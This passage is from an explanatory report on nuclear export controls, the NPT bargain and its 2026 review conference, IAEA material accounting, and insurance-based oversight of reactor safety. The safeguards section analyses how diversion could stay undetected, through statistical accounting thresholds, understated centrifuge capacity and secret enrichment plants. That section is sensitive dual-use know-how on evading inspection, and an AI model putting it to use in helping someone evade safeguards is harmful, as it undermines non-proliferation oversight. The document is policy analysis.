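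In practice, suppliers do not decide independently. A government is more willing to lose a sale if it knows that a competitor will not take it, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exists mainly to provide that confidence. Members tell each other when they refuse certain exports and agree not to undercut those refusals, but this gives no assurance about suppliers outside the group.

The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is the hardest test of these controls. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. Pakistan bought components from many companies instead of a whole enrichment plant, which any exporter would have noticed. It often bought them before the companies' governments had thought to control them.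 In 1978, for example, a British firm was able to ship electrical inverters for centrifuges because they were not yet on Britain's export control list.

China, meanwhile, was outside both the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Khan later said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, roughly enough for two weapons. China has denied helping Pakistan build a bomb. It joined the NPT in 1992 and the suppliers' group in 2004.

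Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using trading companies in Dubai and workshops in several countries. A factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the suppliers' group, made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya. American and British intelligence had a shipment of these parts stopped in October 2003, shortly before Libya gave up its programme.

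Robichaud thinks the controls held up "surprisingly well" against Khan, which is fair for complete plants but less so for parts. Pakistan got its bomb despite the controls, but Libya paid for a large enrichment plant and never got a working one, partly because it lacked the engineers to assemble and run it. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs and parts in 1987 but was not enriching on a large scale until about 2007. Some of that delay came from Iran's own choices rather than from export controls.

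The number of suppliers therefore depends on the good. Few countries can sell an enrichment plant, and their governments know one another. Many ordinary engineering firms can machine a centrifuge part, and their number grows as manufacturing spreads. The UN Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those outside the cartel, to have export controls. But many governments have few officials to enforce them.

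Members can also weaken a cartel by making exceptions. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers' group to exempt India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. In exchange, India put more civil plants under inspection, but it kept its weapons. The exemption gave India much of the trade that the NPT offers states for giving up the bomb.

### Is the bargain too unequal to last?

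Many non-nuclear governments object that they have kept their side of the NPT and the five nuclear-weapon states have not. The division of states into two classes was supposed to be temporary. But in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer make extensions depend on progress towards disarmament.

Article VI requires negotiations but sets no date for disarmament, as defenders of the nuclear powers point out. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. A better defense of the nuclear powers is that arsenals have shrunk. Robichaud puts the combined American and Soviet total at the end of the Cold War at 57,000 weapons. The United States and Russia now have roughly 10,500, about four-fifths fewer. Almost all of the reduction came from the two governments' own decisions and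 the treaties between them.

The bargain may also never have depended on disarmament, because a non-nuclear state gains from the NPT if its neighbours also stay without the bomb, whatever happens to American warheads. The pattern of protest fits this view. In 2017, frustrated governments sought stricter rules instead of building bombs, and 122 of them voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, disagrees. She told reporters in May 2026 that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume they could neglect their own obligations and others would still keep theirs. Resentment may weaken the bargain more slowly, by making non-nuclear states less willing to accept stronger inspection or support punishment.

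### The bargain in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, lapsed on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The pandemic had already stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

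In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep the treaty's limits for at least another year. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) says that Washington never formally replied and that neither country has any remaining obligations under the treaty. It blames American policy, including missile defence, for the treaty's collapse, but the basic sequence of events is not in dispute. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial critical of all three major nuclear powers, says Donald Trump turned the offer down. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China. Beijing has resisted because its arsenal is much smaller.

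The first limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977 and the next agreement never took effect, although both sides broadly observed its limits for several years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* somewhat simplifies this history when it describes the lapse of New START as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic weapons. The superpowers still cooperated against proliferation during that earlier period, so the end of New START need not end their cooperation now. Its effect on alliances may matter more. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) warns that the lapse could further weaken the credibility of American nuclear protection.

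The NPT's members met for their five-yearly review in New York from 27 April to 22 May and failed to agree on a final document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. By the last one, negotiators had removed a reference to a successor to New START, criticism of the expansion of arsenals and any mention of North Korea's weapons. Viet never submitted the text for adoption.

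The immediate dispute was over one sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The American delegate said his government would have accepted the final draft, and he accused Iran of holding the members hostage.

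Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, Iran. Regional issues also deadlocked the conferences in 2015, over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. The two explanations are compatible, since Iran was the final obstacle but by then the text had little left on disarmament for anyone to defend.

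Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three review conferences in a row had never before ended without a final document. A single failure is less unusual. The 1980 conference also ended without one, and the members still made the treaty permanent in 1995. The treaty's legal duties do not depend on these documents, and the treaty still has 191 members. The next review is due in 2031.

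The great powers still say they want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. At the conference, China's delegate called the NPT the "cornerstone" of non-proliferation, and Russia's delegate regretted that the final draft never came up for adoption. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but by December 2026 their governments had not begun arms control negotiations. In 1966, a similar common interest led to private talks and, within a year, a shared draft treaty.

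## How nuclear material is counted and inspected, 1971 to today

Article III of the NPT requires safeguards but does not specify what inspectors may see or what would satisfy them. A committee of member governments settled these points in 1970 and early 1971, and the IAEA's board told the Director General to negotiate with each state on that basis. The agreed terms appear in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a corrected reprint of the 1971 text, which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

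Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into four stages. INFCIRC/153, the 1971 model agreement, belongs to the second, which lasted until 1991, but inspectors still use its method at the sites that states declare. In 2024 safeguards covered 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states offer selected plants for inspection. Nearly all the others have agreements based on the 1971 model. Most of them have little to inspect. Acton counted only 71 states, plus Taiwan, with enough nuclear material for the IAEA to call their activities significant.

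### Why this material suits control

Fissile material is scarce because it has to be manufactured. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and highly enriched uranium does not occur at all. In 2012 the world had 18 civil enrichment plants and five commercial reprocessing plants in operation. Inspectors who watch those plants can see where nearly all new civil material comes from, except any that a state makes in secret.

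The material is also easy to identify at close range. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies, and plutonium emits neutrons as well, so an inspector can hold an instrument against a container and check roughly what is inside. A laboratory can get a more exact answer by dissolving a small sample and measuring it. Detection from a distance, as by a border guard or a satellite, works much less well, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and a modest layer of lead can hide it.

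Nuclear material can be counted because the amount of each isotope stays constant outside a reactor. Inside a reactor, uranium-235 burns up and plutonium forms, but the operator can calculate both from the power the reactor has produced. A gram of plutonium-239 is the same in Japan as in Germany, so the IAEA can use one unit of account everywhere. AI has no such material, and writers usually propose chips as the counterpart.

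### What a state declares and what inspectors check

The consultants of 1946 wanted control to begin at the uranium mine, but INFCIRC/153 exempts mining and ore processing. Its full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. A state lists all its nuclear material in an initial report, which the IAEA uses to build a national inventory. The state also sends the IAEA the design of each plant, and for a new plant it must do so before any nuclear material goes in.

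The IAEA uses each plant's design to divide it into "material balance areas", zones small enough that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. One building might be a single area or several. For each batch, the operator records the weight, the isotopes, and where the material came from or went. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. Usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring everything in the area, then compares the total with the records. The state has to report any gap between the two figures.

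Inspectors then check whether the state's reports match the plant's records, and whether the records match the material. They weigh containers, take samples, test the operator's scales and measure a random selection of items themselves. Because they measure only some of the items, their conclusions are always statistical, as Acton points out.

At most sites, nuclear material is fairly simple to check. Reactors and fuel stores hold it in separate items that an inspector can count, such as fuel assemblies with serial numbers. The count should match the records exactly, and even one missing assembly must be explained. A state that wanted to cheat would have to replace the real fuel with dummies, borrow fuel from another site for the day of the visit, or falsify the shipping records. The IAEA lists all three methods in its 2022 safeguards glossary.

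Seals and cameras make these tricks harder. An inspector who has verified a container can close it with a seal designed to show tampering, and on the next visit only has to check the seal. Cameras over a spent-fuel pond record whether anyone has moved a cask between visits. Both devices let inspectors rely on what they have already verified instead of measuring everything again, though neither measures the material itself.

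The governments that negotiated INFCIRC/153 worried about commercial secrets, and they limited the inspectors in several ways:

- On routine visits inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the records.
- A state may object to an individual inspector and may send escorts with the others.
- Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to plant staff.
- A state can ask for a separate balance area around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the process itself.
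- The IAEA usually gives notice, at least 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent and a week for most others. It may make some routine visits unannounced.

The agreement also caps inspections. A reactor can receive on average no more than 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the cap is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Enriched uranium counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a tonne at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms.

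The cap for a plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg of plutonium is about 2,700 inspector-days, or nine full-time inspectors. A different formula gives about 120 inspector-days for a large enrichment plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of 4 per cent uranium a year. The 1946 consultants' estimate of 300 inspectors was much higher because those inspectors had to judge what the whole plant was for, whereas IAEA inspectors mainly have to check that all the uranium is accounted for.

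Two gaps in the agreement matter more than the cap. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not ban, chiefly submarine reactors, if it informs the IAEA and agrees on the arrangements with it. The IAEA can go beyond the agreed places only through a "special inspection", which requires the state's consent or a decision by the IAEA's board. The system was therefore much stronger at declared sites than at undeclared ones.

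### How much material, and how much warning

INFCIRC/153 defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection" of a diversion of "significant quantities", but gives no number for either phrase. In 1977, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed numbers as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The IAEA still uses the proposed quantities. The table lists them with the IAEA's estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and the detection goals from its 2001 glossary.

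| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

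The goals can be longer in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared activity.

The best-known criticism of the quantities comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that proposed cutting them to about an eighth. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) repeats the NRDC's estimates of how much material a bomb requires. A state with low technical skill would need about 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton bomb, which is roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. A highly skilled state would need 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium for a bomb of that power, and only 1 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton bomb.

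So the size of the error depends on whom the IAEA is trying to catch. For a beginner who wants a bomb like the one used on Nagasaki, 8 kg is too high by about a third at most, and the figure is meant to allow for material lost in manufacture. The factor of eight applies to a skilled designer who would settle for a small explosion. A first bomb of that kind is unlikely, but a state that has worked secretly on design for years may be closer to the skilled designer than to the beginner. If the IAEA lowered its quantities, it would have to check more often, take larger samples and treat more sites as important, though its instruments would be no more accurate. According to Cochran, it was already inspecting less often than its goals implied.

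His objection to the timing is harder to answer. He accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, and calculates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A one-month detection goal then makes little sense, because a state could finish the parts three weeks before the inspectors were due to notice. Even detection within days would leave too little time for a report to the board, a debate in the Security Council and any real pressure on the state.

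Detection can hardly ever be timely for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Warning time depends mostly on the form of the material. A country that holds only low enriched uranium and spent fuel needs months of further work to make a weapon, though secret preparation shortens that time. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which found that a crude reprocessing plant could start up four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. If the country had built the plant before diverting the fuel, the warning would be short.

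### Why large plants are hard to balance

Counting items does not work in a plant that handles liquids, powders or gases. In a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid, some of the plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, and some goes out with the waste. The IAEA calls such sites bulk-handling facilities and expects their books to be slightly off. The size of the gap is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

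Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 530 kg. The material unaccounted for is 20 kg, enough for two bombs. How worrying this is depends on how accurately the operator can measure plutonium.

The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant, a figure it set in the 1970s from operating experience. It expects 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel, 0.2 per cent for enriching uranium, 4 per cent for scrap stores and 25 per cent for waste stores. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is a standard deviation of 80 kg. A gap of 20 kg is well within that range, so the balance alone cannot show whether someone has stolen 20 kg.

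If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should raise an alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, here about 132 kg. But a real loss of 132 kg would trigger an alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 3.3 standard deviations in total. That is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

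| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

An alarm is therefore almost as likely when nothing is missing as when someone has taken enough material for one bomb. At a plant of this size, annual accounting alone adds very little to p, the chance of timely detection. The same method works well at a small plant. With 1 per cent uncertainty, a loss of 8 kg stands out clearly if the plant handles less than about 240 kg a year.

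These numbers are close to a real case. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1990 that the threshold at Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant that Japan was planning, would be 246 kg. Lyman (2005) reports the estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. The IAEA once used this kind of threshold as a more realistic goal for large plants but dropped the term from its criteria in 1991. Some saw this as a move to stricter standards. Lyman, a critic of reprocessing at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suggests that it may instead have hidden an embarrassing result.

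### Shorter periods and closer monitoring

One remedy is to balance the books more often. The uncertainty grows with the amount of material that passes through the plant, so a shorter period has a smaller error. In the same plant, with the same 1 per cent uncertainty, a monthly balance covers 667 kg. The standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the threshold for reliable detection to 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities. A weekly balance would lower the threshold to about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity.

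A weekly balance requires the operator to measure what is inside the plant at the end of each week, when the tanks and pipes are full. Operators can't stop and clean out a large plant that often. The alternative, "near real time accountancy", uses continuous data from the operator and estimates the material in each piece of equipment where direct measurement isn't possible. These estimates add their own errors. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a plant with monthly balances has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Inspectors can lower that chance by setting a higher threshold, but they will then miss more real losses.

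Short periods help most against a sudden theft. A patient state would take a little each month and keep every monthly gap within the normal range, so inspectors have to add the months together to catch it. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year is about 23 kg, which puts the threshold at 76 kg. But if the error comes from something constant, such as a badly calibrated tank, it has the same sign every month and the annual threshold goes back to 264 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error, so the true threshold for slow diversion lies between the two.

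Published results are consistent with this. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study modelled a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, and found that safeguards could generally meet the detection goals for sudden diversion at plants handling up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. A large reprocessing plant handles around five times as much. Measurement may also be somewhat better than the IAEA's standard figure, since Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. At 0.5 per cent, the annual threshold in the example would still be 132 kg.

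The other remedy is to monitor the exits. Plutonium that leaves a plant has to pass through a door, a pipe or a waste drum, and inspectors can put cameras and radiation monitors at those places. These devices do not get less accurate as throughput rises, but they can fail in other ways, for example if the plant has an exit that the inspectors don't know about. This is one reason the IAEA wants to see the design before a plant is built, while it can still check the pipes against the drawings. The protection that all these layers give together is hard to express as a single number, and the IAEA itself calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

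### Discrepancies in practice

Several plants have had accounting gaps well above one significant quantity. Lyman, who cites these examples, is a critic, but operators or governments published most of the figures.

After a fuel plant opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988, plutonium powder collected inside the sealed boxes where machines handled it. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence that 8 kg had been removed. The operator refused the IAEA's request to cut the boxes open until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994. By late 1996 the operator had spent $100 million and reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

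In January 2003 Japan announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had received 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactors were supposed to have sent, almost 3 per cent of the total. A few months later it said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in leftover fuel cladding and 29 kg had decayed into another element, which left 59 kg unexplained. Part of the problem was that reactor operators calculate how much plutonium is in spent fuel, and nobody weighs it before it reaches the plant. An error in the calculation therefore looks like a loss at the plant.

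The clearest test of frequent accounting took place at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant that has since closed. In 2001 officials from its operator and Euratom described near real time accountancy there as "fully operational". In 2005 the operator found that a broken pipe had been leaking for about nine months. The leak released dissolved fuel containing 190 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 20 bombs. The plant's safeguards staff noticed an odd figure about eight months after the leak began, before any safety alarm had alerted the operator. Afterwards the operator said its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

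The Thorp leak is strong evidence that accounting at large plants is not timely. It is weaker evidence about theft, because the liquid ran into a sealed cell and never passed an exit where a monitor could have detected it. No one showed that a state had diverted plutonium in any of these cases. But an honest operator needed months or years to explain the gap, and a dishonest one could use the same explanations to gain time.

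Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's board can respond to delay without proving a diversion, by reporting a state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place. Lyman argues that in practice the agency has been reluctant to treat an unexplained discrepancy as a violation. That caution is understandable when large discrepancies are normal even at plants where nothing has been diverted, but it makes accounting less of a deterrent than it is supposed to be.

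### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Uranium is easier to account for than plutonium, and instruments can clearly distinguish its civil and military grades. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a practical bomb needs 80 per cent or more. The IAEA's rules tighten at 20 per cent, where the significant quantity and the detection goal both drop.

The percentages make uranium enriched to 4 per cent seem further from 90 per cent than it is. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent there are 24, and at 90 per cent there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enrichment removes uranium-238, so a plant that has reached 4 per cent has already removed more than 80 per cent of it.

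Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and x is the share of uranium-235. The next table applies the formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It assumes that waste from natural uranium still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and that material from the later steps goes back into the plant once it has fallen to the natural level. The last column is for a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year.

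| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work left | Work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 0% | 13 months |
| 4% | 750 kg | 1,380 units | 74% | 3 months |
| 20% | 130 kg | 430 units | 92% | 1 month |
| 60% | 42 kg | 110 units | 98% | 8 days |

NPEC (2004), a study from an American non-proliferation group, puts the work remaining to enrich reactor fuel to weapons grade at one-fifth of the total, slightly less than the table does. The share depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. A state in a hurry can leave more, which takes more feed but less work, and the share then falls to a fifth or lower.

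The table also shows a weakness in the 20 per cent line. Cochran points out that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Just below the line, that much uranium counts as one significant quantity, but enriching it further would produce about 80 kg of weapons material, or three significant quantities. This matters more as some designers of new reactors ask for fuel just under 20 per cent, which would leave less than a tenth of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade.

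Inspectors at a declared enrichment plant have to check that nobody is making highly enriched uranium and that no uranium is missing, without learning how the centrifuges work. In the early 1980s six countries, including the three behind Urenco, agreed on a compromise in which inspectors verify material outside the centrifuge halls and can enter the halls at short notice. Since the mid-1990s inspectors have also taken dust samples in the halls, which makes high enrichment in a declared plant much harder to hide.

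It is harder to detect a plant that makes more ordinary reactor-grade uranium than it declares. In an analysis that Cochran quotes, Miller noted that the IAEA could not verify a centrifuge plant's true capacity. An operator could understate it, bring in undeclared uranium after the monthly inspection and remove the extra product before the next one. Every measurement would show uranium at a permitted enrichment level, and the books would balance because neither the undeclared feed nor the extra product was recorded.

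The extra uranium could then go to a second, secret plant. Miller estimated that a plant with 5,000 units of capacity would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor. It could produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. If it started with reactor-grade uranium instead, it could make enough for a bomb in about three months, well within the IAEA's one-year goal for detecting the loss of that material.

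## How insurance came to police reactor safety, 1957 to today

IAEA inspectors check that a reactor's fuel is accounted for, but not whether the reactor is safe to run. In the United States, insurers help check reactor safety, but they don't help with non-proliferation because they don't have to pay when a government builds a bomb.

In the 1950s nobody could say how likely a reactor accident was or how much damage it would do. American insurers together offered $60 million of cover, far less than a bad accident might cost, and companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry the private insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and capped victims' total claims at the combined $560 million.

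### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

Congress has since moved most of the cost from the government to the industry. The current rules are in NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactor safety. After an accident at a large reactor, the money would come from these sources in turn:

1. The plant's liability insurance pays the first $500 million. The policy also covers others who might be liable, such as the reactor's manufacturer, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a severe accident they don't have to prove negligence either.
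2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This is called a retrospective premium because nobody pays it until an accident has happened.
3. If that is still too little, each operator can owe another 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Above that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress has to decide whether to help the victims.

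The pool has 95 reactors, including one in California that closed decades ago. In millions of dollars, the first two layers come to

500 + 95 × 158 = 15,510

or about $15.5 billion. The surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion. Congressional Research Service (2025) uses the same premium and the same 95 reactors. The American Nuclear Society gives a total of about $16.1 billion, which is what the formula yields with the surcharge and 94 reactors. Each reactor that leaves the pool takes at least $158 million of cover with it. The second layer would also arrive slowly, because an operator pays it in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor.

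Congress created the retrospective premium in 1975, initially set at $5 million per reactor. The government's share of the coverage then shrank as the industry grew. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), that share reached zero for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th. Eighty premiums of $5 million, plus $160 million of private insurance, equaled the original $560 million liability limit.

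The next table shows how the current rules would divide the cost of accidents of different sizes.

| Damage to the public | First layer pays | Each reactor in the pool owes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $184 billion |

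The top row is what insurers paid after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The bottom row is roughly the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, though that figure includes cleaning up the plant itself, which liability insurance would not cover.

Companies owe the same retrospective premium for each reactor they own, whoever caused the accident. A company whose only reactor did $10 billion of damage would owe $100 million, and so would a blameless company with one reactor on the other side of the country. The premium therefore gives an operator little extra reason to be careful with its own plant, but a good reason to worry about the safety of the other 94 reactors.

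A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells the first layer. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22 per cent of the sum insured. At that rate, insurers with no expenses would break even if each site had one accident about every 450 years and every claim were for the full amount. ANI also sends engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find.

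### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Little radiation got out, and the NRC has found no detectable health effects.

The liability insurance worked well. Adjusters paid living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later sent back what they hadn't spent. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The total came to $71 million, about half of the $140 million available in the first layer, so the other operators never had to pay a retrospective premium.

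The plant itself was a much bigger problem. The clean-up took about 12 years and cost $973 million, but the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The owner also had to buy electricity to replace what the reactor no longer produced. Utilities responded in 1980 by founding Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It first covered the cost of replacement power and soon added damage to plants. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, which only NEIL sells, so that an operator can afford to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor.

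The utilities had already set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect their plants. They feared that another accident anywhere would end the industry, because the country could make its electricity in other ways. Walter McCarthy, head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls Three Mile Island the industry's "first significant wake-up call" and says it exposed problems with hardware, procedures, training and attitudes.

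Insurance had not been enough to make the industry confront its safety problems. ANI was already covering the plant's liability, and since 1975 the operators had in effect been insuring one another. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) grants that sceptics have a point here, but he adds that operators created no mutual until after the accident, and takes this as a sign that mutuals police their members better than ordinary insurers do. However, some utilities had founded a property mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited (later merged into NEIL), in 1973, before the accident and before INPO existed.

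### From inspection to the power to close a plant

INPO has no legal power over its members. It depends on a chain of pressures, of which insurance is one.

1. Inspection. A team from INPO and other power companies visits each reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The team looks at the staff, the equipment, the procedures and the management.
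2. Rating. INPO gives the plant a number, with 1 as the best.
3. Peer pressure. INPO briefs the company's chief executive in front of his own managers. Once a year it also shows the grades of all the companies to a closed meeting of chief executives.
4. Insurance. A company has to belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL. Since the NRC requires the insurance and nobody else sells it, an operator can hardly leave INPO, although membership is officially voluntary.
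5. Premiums. A plant's rating affects what it pays and how much cover it can get, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also list insurance rates among its ways of holding members to account.
6. The regulator. If nothing else works, the NRC can order a plant to shut down or revoke its licence.

Observers of the system mostly talk about the third step. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) repeats a chief executive's description of the annual meeting to the political scientist Joseph Rees. He said the executives with the best plants get praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom sit through a frank discussion of their problems. He called it "management by embarrassment". An executive at another company told Claims Journal (2010) that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back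 immediately".

INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame the worst plants. Rees read dozens of them and found them oddly tactful, because the chief executives who ran INPO were nervous about what might become public. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and according to Ellis, the discussions became more candid. The change probably made the inspections more useful, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how good they are.

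The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards, and found much the same a year later. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives, but the next inspection went badly too. An industry panel then criticised senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes, and the plant improved.

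In March 1987, before the managers left, the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. The company was losing money every day that its reactors stood idle, and only the NRC could let them restart. Taylor and Wolak present the managers' departure as INPO making the industry accountable, which is true but incomplete. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that INPO had shared its ignored warnings with the NRC as well as the board. Neither account mentions a higher insurance premium.

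Premiums probably give companies only a weak incentive to run their plants safely. The average site paid ANI about $1.5 million in 2025, while Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. NEIL's charges may matter more, but a company that ignores the cost of shutdowns is unlikely to change its practices for an insurance discount. The threat of losing insurance altogether is much stronger, though it mainly keeps companies in INPO and doesn't by itself make them run their plants well.

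### Did reactors become safer?

Several measures improved after 1979. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so owners run them whenever they can, and the share of its possible output that a reactor produces therefore shows how often something goes wrong. The average for American reactors rose from under 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. A 1996 study by Paul David and colleagues, cited by Taylor and Wolak, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants that had been the worst. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), covers the early years after the accident and concludes that industry self-regulation changed how companies ran their plants.

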